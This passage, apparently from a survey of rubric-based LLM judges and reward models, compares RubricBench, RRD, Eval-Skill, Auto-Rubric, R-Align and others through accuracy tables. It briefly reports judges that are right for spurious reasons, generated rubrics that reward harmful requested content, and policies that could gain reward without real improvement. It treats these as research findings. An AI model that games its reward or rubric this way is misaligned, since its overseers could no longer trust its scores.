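Seven models judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric they had written from the prompt, and with the experts' rubric. With either kind of rubric, the models received the same instructions to mark each response on every criterion before choosing between the two responses.

| Preference accuracy (%) | No rubric | Model's own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics |
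| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 19 points from using its own rubrics, but the other models gained only 1.6 to 6.5 from using theirs. Most models scored about 27 points higher with rubrics written by human experts than with generated ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which did best with its own rubrics, still gained 22 points from the experts' rubrics.

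People also judged less accurately with generated rubrics than with the experts'. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics, but only 61% of the time with Gemini's. They didn't judge any pairs without a rubric, so it's unclear whether Gemini's rubrics were worse for them than none.

The gap varies a great deal by subject. These are the scores for Gemini 3 Flash:

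| | Share of pairs (%) | Accuracy with own rubric (%) | Accuracy with human rubric (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 8.8 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Science and mathematics | 23.8 | 65.2 | 84.4 |
| Code | 23.9 | 59.0 | 88.2 |
| Chat | 36.5 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Safety | 7.0 | 25.3 | 91.3 |

The gap is smallest for instruction following, where users state most of their requirements. OpenRubrics also did best on such tasks. Safety has by far the largest gap but makes up so little of the benchmark that it accounts for less than 5 of the 27 points.

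It's unclear whether the experiment compares rubrics with free-form reasoning. The paper describes the judge without a rubric as giving its verdict directly, but the published prompt for this condition asks for thorough reasoning first. If the judges followed that prompt, self-written rubrics beat free-form reasoning by a few points for most models. If they gave only a verdict, the gain might come from writing anything at all before the verdict.

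In the benchmark's other results, RM-R1 32B scored 44.6% and the 14B BR-RM scored 46.3%, while prompted judges that wrote their own rubrics scored between 45.2% and 58.1%. These scores don't settle the question, because the judges have different base models and the filtering may have penalized some models more than others.

### More samples and more revision

RubricBench found that spending more computing time on model-written rubrics made little difference to accuracy. When several rubrics were sampled for each prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. When the models revised their rubrics repeatedly, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 58.0% to 58.2%.

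By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the experts' rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight. The generated samples may have included some good rubrics, since C2 found that a model can usually write both helpful and misleading ones for the same pair. But C2 used the preference label to tell them apart, and a judge doesn't have that label in deployment.

### Recall, hallucination rate and structural F1

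To measure how closely a generated rubric resembles the experts', the developers had a language model compare the criteria one by one. A generated criterion matches a human one only if both would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so a vaguer version doesn't count. Three measures follow:

- Rubric recall is the share of human criteria with at least one match.
- Hallucination rate is the share of generated criteria with no match.
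- Structural F1 is 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), where precision is 1 minus the hallucination rate.

Suppose experts wrote four criteria for the pasta question. They require the response to advise a longer cooking time, state correctly how altitude affects the boiling point, suggest tasting the pasta, and begin with the answer. Suppose also that a model wrote the five criteria below.

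| Generated criterion | Matching human criterion | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the cook to boil the pasta for longer | Longer cooking time | Pass | Fail |
| Opens with a yes or no | Begins with the answer | Pass | Fail |
| Explains its advice | None | Pass | Pass |
| Gives a number of minutes | None | Fail | Pass |
| Has a friendly tone | None | Fail | Pass |

Two of the four human criteria have a match, so recall is 50%. Three of the five generated criteria have no match, so the hallucination rate is 60% and precision is 40%. Structural F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. "Explains its advice" doesn't match the criterion about the boiling point because a wrong explanation would also pass it. Both responses pass three of the generated criteria, so the generated rubric doesn't separate them, whereas A passes three of the human criteria and B passes none.

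The measured values for five ways of prompting a model to write rubrics were:

| Method | Structural F1 (%) | Recall (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Criteria per rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RocketEval | 38.3 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 38.2 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 14.6 |
| OpenRubric | 31.5 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 28.3 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 13.2 |
| TICK | 24.8 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 6.3 |

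OpenRubric here is a prompt, not the trained generator from the OpenRubrics project. CheckEval, which had the highest recall, starts from high-level criteria that people chose.

The term "hallucination" is harsh, because a generated criterion that matches nothing in the human rubric may still be sensible. The rate also depends on length. If a human rubric has five criteria and a generated one has 15, the generated rubric has a hallucination rate of 67% even if it matches each of the five once. Resemblance to the experts' rubrics also doesn't predict accuracy well. RocketEval's F1 is ten points higher than Auto-Rubric's, but Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 56.6% with RocketEval and 56.8% with Auto-Rubric.

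### Criteria that models leave out

In the published examples, the missing criteria mostly concern whether a response should do what the user literally asked. One user wants Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB, another database system, and handles "all the cases". The experts' rubric requires the response to acknowledge that this is unrealistic and to define what the code supports. The generated rubric requires programming libraries and design patterns that the user never mentioned. It favors a response that falsely claims to handle every case over one that states its limits.

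Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria reward a response that asks for the rate, while the generated criteria reward a calculation that assumes 3%. When a user requests a fetishistic description of a real singer's body, the experts require a refusal, but the generated rubric checks for the requested details.

Besides setting a standard, criteria like these give the judge information it would otherwise have to work out, such as that complete conversion is unrealistic. The 27-point gap therefore reflects the experts' understanding of the task as well as their skill at writing criteria.

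Even with good criteria, a judge can reach a bad verdict. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code snippet the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, both responses met every criterion, so the judge made up a new one to decide between them.

### RRD: splitting criteria that are too broad

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generated rubrics can be worse than none. When GPT-4o judged pairs from JudgeBench with rubrics written from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. The paper's method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), tries to repair such rubrics without preference labels.

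RRD first collects eight sample responses to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model reads them and writes an initial rubric. If more than two responses satisfy a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad and asks the model for two narrower ones. For the pasta question, most responses would satisfy "Explains how altitude affects cooking", so the model might add "States that water boils at a lower temperature" and "States that pasta needs longer in cooler water".

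Each new criterion then has to pass two filters. One removes criteria that favor a response by Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over one by GPT-4o. The other removes criteria that overlap with existing ones or contradict them. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, this expanded the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

More criteria help only if they add new information. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of a wrong verdict. For m criteria with equal weights, it is

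P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Here μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better response, σ² is the variance of its noise, and ρ is the correlation between the noise of any two criteria. A criterion that picks the better response 65% of the time and the worse one 35% has a μ of 0.3. With σ² set to 1 for simplicity, going from 7 to 20 independent criteria lowers the bound from 0.73 to 0.41. If ρ is 0.3 instead, the bound only falls from 0.89 to 0.87.

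RRD therefore gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other. It estimates the correlations from unlabelled responses, transforms the criteria's scores so they are no longer correlated (whitening), and weights the transformed scores equally. The table shows results with equal weights and with these adjusted weights.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE votes | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE votes |
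| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric from prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, RRD more than recovered the 12.7 points lost, but most of the recovery came from basing the rubrics on sample responses, before any splitting. On PPE's human votes, rubrics based on sample responses still did worse than no rubric, while RRD did better with either kind of weighting.

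The judging instructions may have caused much of the original loss. They require the judge to check one response against one criterion at a time and to ignore its own opinions and outside knowledge. A judge given only broad criteria therefore can't use its knowledge to find the wrong answer in a JudgeBench pair. Both answers may also satisfy the same criteria and tie.

RRD's score on JudgeBench also depended on which model wrote the sample responses. It fell from 73.3% to 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, but was 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone. Gemini probably solved more of the problems, and its solutions could reach the judge through the rubric. The prompt forbids criteria that answer the question directly, but it also recommends self-contained criteria, such as one that names Ottawa as Canada's capital.

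Splitting can also distort what the user wanted. In an example from PPE, a user asks for a sales email that is "as short as possible", and the initial rubric sets a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has no word limit. Its 30 criteria include an analogy, a case study, statistics and a description of the work process, and an email that met them all would be long. Because PPE's voters tend to favor longer responses, criteria like these may improve accuracy without reflecting what the user asked for.

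### Closing the gap with preference data or past rubrics

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge scored 55.2% without a rubric, 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with rubrics written by experts. It scored 57.6% with a reproduction of RRD, so splitting and filtering didn't improve on the judge's own rubrics on these pairs. Rubrics from Rubric-ARM's trained generator lowered its accuracy to 52.0%.

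Their own method scored 82.8%, almost as high as the experts' rubrics. It selects criteria from a shared bank rather than writing a new rubric for each prompt. To build the bank, a language model compares the responses in about 36,600 preference pairs and identifies criteria that separate good responses from bad ones. Training learns a weight for each criterion and a selector that picks six criteria based only on the prompt. It concentrates on pairs that the current criteria rank incorrectly or only barely rank correctly, and makes these pairs harder by adding new responses that are plausible but inferior.

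If this result holds up, a judge doesn't need an expert to write criteria for every prompt, but it does need preference data to learn which criteria matter. The training pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training pairs that shared long word sequences with the test sets, but the remaining pairs may still reflect the habits of the same annotators. A test on pairs from an unrelated source, with expert rubrics for comparison, would show how much this affects the result.

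Reusing human rubrics has helped less so far. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, gave a generator access to 917 of the benchmark's human rubrics and tested it on 230 other pairs. Their method links criteria that check the same kind of requirement in different subjects. For example, it could adapt a criterion about service charges from a restaurant booking to a hotel request with a total budget. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 53.3%, which closed 22% of the gap to human rubrics. The gain is about 14 pairs, so its size is uncertain.

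The problem also appears in medicine, where physicians wrote the rubrics for a test set called HealthBench. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes generated rubrics that capture the general intent of the physicians' criteria but miss the clinical detail. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5. The researchers altered responses to do better or worse on either the generated rubric or the physicians' rubric, then scored them on the other. Changes that lowered a response's score on one rubric also lowered it on the other, but changes that raised the score on one didn't reliably raise it on the other. A policy trained on generated criteria could therefore gain reward without giving answers that physicians would rate more highly.

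## Eval-Skill and Auto-Rubric: one set of instructions for many prompts

OpenRubrics, CDRRM, C2 and Rubric-ARM write a new rubric for every prompt or pair of responses. Auto-Rubric (October 2025) and Eval-Skill (June 2026) give the judge one fixed set of instructions for many prompts. Both use preference labels to find those instructions, and neither changes the judge's weights.

### A retest of per-prompt rubrics

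The case for Eval-Skill begins with an experiment in which rubrics made judges less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues tested judges on five domains of RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four responses. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.04% without a rubric to 50.63% with rubrics it wrote. Rubric-ARM trains a judge and a rubric generator in turns. Its judge scored 62.01% alone and 60.79% with that generator's rubrics.

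| Accuracy (%) | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Safety | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 52.2 | 74.4 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| with its own rubrics | 45.3 | 74.0 | 58.1 | 34.7 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| with Rubric-RM's rubrics | 43.1 | 76.7 | 56.6 | 37.8 | 42.4 | 51.3 |
| with Rubric-ARM's rubrics | 47.7 | 77.7 | 51.8 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 51.6 |
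| Rubric-ARM's judge, no rubric | 56.5 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| with Rubric-ARM's rubrics | 51.8 | 89.0 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 42.7 | 60.8 |

The average weights each domain equally, and most of the losses were in safety. Safety accounted for 5.7 of the 6.4 points that Qwen3-8B lost with its own rubrics. Its average over the other four domains fell by only 0.9 points, and Rubric-ARM's judge gained 3.4 points on those four when it used its generator's rubrics. Every set of rubrics helped with precise instructions. Rubric-RM's rubrics raised Qwen3-8B's score on them from 30.0% to 37.8%. That gain is only about five of the roughly 60 test prompts, but OpenRubrics also did best on explicit requirements.

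Rubrics probably hurt performance on safety prompts because a generator that sees only a harmful request tends to list what the request asks for as criteria, so a refusal fails most of them.

Two other groups found the same weakness on safety. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B's own rubrics raised its overall accuracy on RubricBench but lowered its safety accuracy from 60.0% to 48.8%, and that it scored 25.0% on safety with Rubric-ARM's rubrics. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini apply rubrics from several generators to RM-Bench's safety pairs. It scored 74.1% with Rubric-ARM's rubrics and 74.8% with Rubric-RM's, but 89.9% with rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote from a simple prompt, so per-prompt rubrics can work well on safety. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, Rubric-ARM's and Rubric-RM's rubrics did at least as well as Gemini's.

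All three groups were testing rivals to their own methods. Yue and colleagues also gave every judge the same prompt rather than the one it was trained with, which could have lowered the scores of Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM. But Rubric-RM scored 74.2% on hard chat in their test, almost the same as the 74.1% in the OpenRubrics paper, so the common prompt doesn't seem to have lowered its score there.

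### Missing criteria and flat lists

Yue and colleagues sampled 200 wrong judgments from each domain to find the causes. Qwen3-8B had written the rubrics and applied them to make these judgments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then assigned each error a cause from RIFT, a taxonomy based on experts' critiques of real rubrics. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes this taxonomy.

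Missing criteria caused the most failures (34.2%). Under the RIFT definitions in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), this means the rubric omits a checkable requirement that the prompt implies. Misaligned or rigid criteria, which don't suit the responses being compared, caused another 24.1%. In mathematics and precise instructions, failures often came from the judge, which tried to verify the answer as the rubric required but got it wrong.

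The rubric faults counted in these percentages didn't necessarily cause the wrong verdicts. Qwen3-8B was wrong 43% of the time without a rubric and 49% with one, so it would probably have misjudged many of the same cases anyway.

Yue and colleagues also object to the format of most generated rubrics, which is a flat list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. Suppose the list for the pasta question were:

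> 1. The facts are correct.
> 2. The response gives a specific number of minutes.
> 3. The tone is friendly.

Response B passes two items and A passes one, so a judge that counted passes would choose B. A procedure could avoid this:

> First compare the advice. If the responses disagree about whether to cook the pasta for longer, work out which is right and choose it. If both are right, compare their clarity, then their tone. Reward an exact number of minutes only if the user asked for one.

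The procedure includes a direct comparison, an order of priorities and a condition, which are hard to express as separate checks on each response. But some rubric methods already set priorities, as OpenRubrics does with its "gatekeeper" criterion.

### Searching for a procedure with 100 labelled cases

Eval-Skill puts a text file called a skill into the judge's prompt. The skill contains a workflow, which sets out the evaluation steps, and a list of principles. Each principle has a condition, a rule, an example and a mistake to avoid. Yue and colleagues use DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write one skill for each domain of a benchmark, normally from 100 of its labelled cases.

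The search starts with workflows. The judge evaluates each of the 100 cases five times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads the judgments and correct answers for four cases at a time and drafts a workflow from each batch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes five new workflows with different priorities, using the drafts as references. The judge tries all five on the 100 cases, and the search continues with the two most accurate and a third that merges them.

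Next, the judge re-evaluates the cases with each of the three workflows. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds principles based on the new judgments and merges the principles from all the batches into one list. It repeats the merging in different orders for the most promising workflow, because the order affects the result. The final skill is the version, with or without principles, that is most accurate on the 100 cases.

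The skill for factual questions tells the judge to verify every claim and eliminate responses with major errors. The judge then considers the user's instructions, the intended audience and suitable caution, with clarity as a tiebreaker. On the pasta question, the judge would eliminate B for its claim about the boiling point without considering B's friendly tone.

| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | No guidance | Own rubrics | Naive skill | Eval-Skill |
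| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 46.1 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 50.6 | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 68.7 | 84.9 | 86.8 |

Eval-Skill added 12 to 19 points on RewardBench 2. It added less on other benchmarks, raising Qwen3-8B from 82.4% to 87.0% on RewardBench and from 71.9% to 77.3% on RM-Bench. The naive skill, a simpler fixed text, produced most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gain. For Qwen3-8B, the naive skill added 5.9 points, 4.2 of them from safety, whereas Eval-Skill improved all five domains.

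The ablation gives little evidence that judges need a workflow. With Qwen3-8B, skills containing only principles scored 69.8%, less than a point below the full method, and they did slightly better than it on RewardBench. But the principles still have more structure than a flat list, because they include conditions and can rank priorities.

### What the judge could learn from the labelled cases

The 100 cases come from the same benchmark domain as the test cases, with similar prompts and the same labelling method, so a skill can capture the benchmark's conventions, such as when its labels favor a refusal. The rubric generators had no such examples. A fairer comparison would have given them the same 100 cases, or added some of the cases to the prompt of the judge that had no skill.

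Yue and colleagues provide some evidence that the skills are specific to their domains. When Qwen3-8B used the skill for the Focus domain on factual questions, its accuracy fell from 52% to about 41%, whereas the factuality skill raised it to 64%. A developer would therefore have to know the kind of question before choosing a skill. One skill for all the subjects in JudgeBench helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which had trouble following its branches. On medical comparisons built from HealthBench, Eval-Skill raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 0.8 points.

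The skills transferred much better between judges than between domains. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 87.1% on RewardBench 2 with skills based on Qwen3-8B's judgments, slightly higher than with skills based on its own. This suggests that the skills mostly describe what makes a response better according to a domain's labels, and don't just correct one model's mistakes.

Fixed instructions may also help without labels from the benchmark. *Skill-RM* (2026) describes a judge that follows a reusable, handwritten skill to collect evidence on each criterion and combine it into a score. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, Skill-RM raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.9 points, and Eval-Skill raised it by 7.4. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Skill-RM's evaluation includes the Ties domain and uses a different number of samples.

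### Auto-Rubric: verify each criterion, then remove the duplicates

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, which looks for criteria that suit any kind of prompt. Qwen3-32B reads a preference pair with its label and writes criteria that should favor the preferred response. If a judge applying these criteria chooses the wrong response, Qwen3-32B gets feedback and revises them, up to ten times.

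For the pasta pair, the first attempt might be "Prefer the response with more specific advice." The judge would choose B because it gives a number of minutes, and the revision might then be "Prefer the response whose scientific explanation is correct."

By the end, the criteria led to the recorded label for 95.8% of HelpSteer3's human-labelled pairs and 99.2% of UltraFeedback's GPT-4-labelled pairs. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's ratings are easier to explain because they are more consistent than people's.

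Many pairs produce similar criteria, so Auto-Rubric selects a varied subset. It turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and measures the variety of a set R by its coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

The columns of E are the criteria's vectors, |R| is the number of criteria and ε is a constant, set to 0.5. Suppose each vector has length 1. A single criterion about accuracy has a coding rate of ½ log 5, or 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion about response length, with a vector at right angles to the first, raises the rate to ½ log 9, or 1.10. Adding a second accuracy criterion with the same vector as the first instead leaves the rate at 0.80, and adding that duplicate to the accuracy and length criteria lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07. Auto-Rubric keeps adding the criterion that raises the coding rate most, and stops when new criteria raise it too little.

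This happened after only 70 preference pairs, with about 60 criteria. A language model then organized them under five headings, which for HelpSteer3 are factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, completeness, and fidelity to tone and context. The coding rate measures only variety, so an unusual but useless criterion could also score well. Still, in an ablation with Qwen3-32B as the judge, selecting criteria by coding rate beat selecting them at random by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2.

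### Seventy pairs against millions

| Preference accuracy (%) | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 92.9 | 74.4 | 86.9 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| with a hand-written prompt (Arena-Hard) | 85.6 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| with Inverse Constitutional AI | 93.1 | 79.7 | 88.2 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| with Auto-Rubric, human labels | 93.5 | 80.9 | 88.3 | 75.7 | 84.6 |
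| with Auto-Rubric, GPT-4 labels | 93.1 | 80.5 | 88.6 | 75.4 | 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2, scalar, Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 82.0 |
| Skywork-V2, scalar, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 90.9 |

Xie and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3-8B with their rubric beat a Skywork reward model built on the same base, 80.9% to 78.2% on RewardBench 2, although they used only 70 preference pairs and Skywork had trained on 26 million. But Qwen3-8B already matched that Skywork model's average without any rubric. It reasoned at length before each verdict and took a majority vote on three of the four benchmarks, so much of its strength came from extra computation. The other Skywork model, built on Llama, beat Auto-Rubric by 6.3 points on average.

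The rubric itself added 2.8 points to Qwen3-8B's average. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that condenses preferences into a short list of principles, added almost as much. With Qwen3-32B, Auto-Rubric beat Inverse Constitutional AI by 2.7 points, and nearly all of that difference came from JudgeBench.

Having the criteria mattered more than how they were formatted. Qwen3-32B scored 75.6% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric, 81.1% with Auto-Rubric's criteria as a flat list, and 82.3% with them grouped under the five headings. A flat list can help a judge considerably, so the format is unlikely to be the main reason Qwen3-8B's own rubrics did so badly in the Eval-Skill experiments.

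### Human and AI preferences as sources

Criteria derived from human labels worked about as well as those derived from GPT-4's ratings. With Qwen3-8B, they averaged 84.60% and 84.42%, respectively. The gap was slightly larger with Qwen3-32B (86.26% against 85.09%) and Claude 4 Sonnet (88.85% against 88.04%). Xie and colleagues conclude that the source of the preferences matters little.

This doesn't show that people and GPT-4 have the same preferences. Qwen3-32B wrote both sets of criteria, and both include accuracy, compliance and clarity, which most people and models would endorse. The four benchmarks also mostly test correctness and safety, where tastes differ less than in ordinary chat.

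*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested reusable criteria on ordinary preferences. The researchers used six methods to extract criteria from 1,000 pairs in each of four datasets, three of which contain human choices. They then tested three judges using these criteria on 3,000 other pairs from each dataset. Auto-Rubric had the highest average accuracy, 68.7%, but the other four existing methods scored between 67.5% and 68.2%.

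Auto-Rubric's criteria probably weren't responsible even for this small lead. On UltraFeedback, only 3% of them applied to a typical prompt, so the judge often had almost no relevant criteria. Xie and colleagues found that their own five headings applied much more widely. Each helped to distinguish between the responses in at least 72% of test pairs. The method may have produced narrower criteria from Roy and colleagues' data.

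Roy and colleagues' own criteria did worse at first, with 65.0% accuracy. Their method had favored criteria on which the two responses often differed, such as length, even if people chose the longer response only about half the time. When they kept only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, accuracy rose to 68.6%. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, even the improved criteria did worse than no rubric.

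### Fixed criteria and criteria for each prompt

Fixed criteria didn't lower safety scores the way per-prompt rubrics did. Auto-Rubric raised Qwen3-32B's safety score on RewardBench 2 from 77.1% to 87.5%, although none of its five headings mentions safety. A general instruction to be accurate and clear at least doesn't require the harmful content a user requested.

But fixed criteria can't include the facts that decide a particular comparison. Auto-Rubric's instruction to verify key claims would help with the pasta question only if the judge knew how altitude affects boiling. A rubric written for that question could state the fact. In RubricBench, the rubrics experts wrote for each prompt raised accuracy far more than any fixed set described here, though on pairs selected for their difficulty. Deng and colleagues argue that what carries over between prompts is usually the underlying requirement,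 rather than the wording of a criterion or a whole rubric.

Developers can also repair per-prompt rubrics. In RubricArmor, one model tries to write a bad response that passes every criterion, and another revises the rubric so that the response fails. For the pasta question, the bad response might advise a longer cooking time because "water boils at a higher temperature", and the revised rubric would require the correct reason. Yang and colleagues found that this method raised average accuracy over nine sets of comparisons from 70.1% to 77.1%, and accuracy on RM-Bench's safety pairs reached 91.6%. RubricArmor takes up to seven rounds of attack and repair for every prompt, whereas Yue and colleagues need one or two hours on one or two GPUs to create a skill for a whole domain.

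The bank of criteria that Sun and colleagues built lies between the two approaches, because the bank is fixed but the criteria selected from it change with the prompt. It nearly matched the experts' rubrics on RubricBench overall, but scored 83.8% on safety, compared with 92.5% for the experts' rubrics. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to rare distinctions, such as exactly when a response should refuse.

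## R-Align and EnGRICH: right verdicts reached for wrong reasons

Eval-Skill and Auto-Rubric give a judge better instructions, but a judge can reach the right verdict without following them. Training often does nothing to discourage this. RM-R1, Branch-and-Rethink and Mix-GRM all rewarded only the verdict during reinforcement learning, and Con-J sorted its training judgments by verdict. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a bad method often produces the right verdict because only two are possible, whereas in mathematics it seldom produces the right answer because so many are possible.

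Two papers from February 2026 measure how often judges are right for poor reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a correct verdict with an unsound rationale "spurious correctness". *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures rationale consistency, meaning how many of a human annotator's reasons the judge also gives. Both papers then use their comparisons as a training reward.

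### Measuring the reasons

A second language model, called the meta-judge, looks for spurious correctness by comparing the judge's rationale with a reference rationale for the same pair. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the judge names them explicitly. Vague remarks such as "A is more detailed" fail the check.

Suppose the reference for the pasta pair names B's false claim about the boiling point. A judge that prefers A "because it is shorter and has a plainer tone" has the right verdict but fails. Over a whole test set, Lai and colleagues calculate:

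Spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose rationale fails / all correct verdicts

Fidelity score = correct verdicts whose rationale passes / all pairs

If a judge is right on eight of ten pairs and three of those eight rationales fail, spurious correctness is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the fidelity score is 5/10, or 50%. A correct verdict would also count as spuriously correct if the judge detected the decisive flaw but its rationale omitted it.

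Rationale consistency measures how well a judge's reasons match a human annotator's. GPT-5 splits the annotator's written justification into separate reasons, and the judge lists its own, usually five. A language model then matches the two lists, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can be matched only once, so a single broad remark can't count several times. The result for a pair of responses is the sum of the match scores divided by the number of human reasons.

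Suppose an annotator gave three reasons for choosing pasta response A:

1. B is wrong about the boiling point.
2. B's advice would leave the pasta undercooked.
3. B opens with needless praise.

The judge gives five reasons: A is shorter, B gets the physics of boiling backwards, A is better organized, B flatters the cook, and A sounds more confident. The judge's second reason matches the annotator's first, and its fourth matches the annotator's third. If both matches score 1, rationale consistency is 2/3. The same rationale would pass R-Align's check if the reference treated the boiling point as decisive.

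This difference in strictness affects the results. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode missed the decisive reason for only 11.7% of its correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues tested 19 models on pairs from the same dataset, and even the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Judges that predict preferences about equally well can differ widely in their reasons. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the meta-judge for these results:

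| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy (%) | HelpSteer3 spurious correctness (%) | PPE votes accuracy (%) | PPE votes spurious correctness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 76.0 | 11.7 | 64.7 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5 | 75.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 64.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
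| RM-R1 32B, from a DeepSeek model | 73.2 | 50.7 | 64.9 | 46.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 62.4 |

The models in this table differ by only two points in accuracy on PPE's human votes, but their rates of spurious correctness range from 7% to 62%. RRM-32B is a reward reasoning model, trained on verdicts without explicit criteria. The RM-R1 version that writes criteria has a lower rate of spurious correctness than the one that doesn't, although the two also start from different models.

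Lai and colleagues report that reasoning before the verdict reduces spurious correctness. The rate fell for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but rose on all three test sets for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. The models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one published case, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotator noted that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over the limit, and that response B omitted the idea of playing in advance. Both models preferred B, as the annotator had, but o3 gave three of the annotator's four reasons and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji and a heading that described the texts as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

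Wang and colleagues call such cases deceptive alignment. The term usually refers to a model that hides its aims, but these results give no evidence that the judges intend to mislead anyone.

Both measures depend on a language model to compare reasons. Rationale consistency barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced a Qwen model in this role (R² = 0.983). For R-Align, people repeated the task of the meta-judge, Gemini, on 53 cases, and its decisions agreed well with theirs (F1 = 0.90). These checks suggest that the comparisons are reliable, but they don't test whether the reference reasons are right.

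### Predicting the quality of a trained policy

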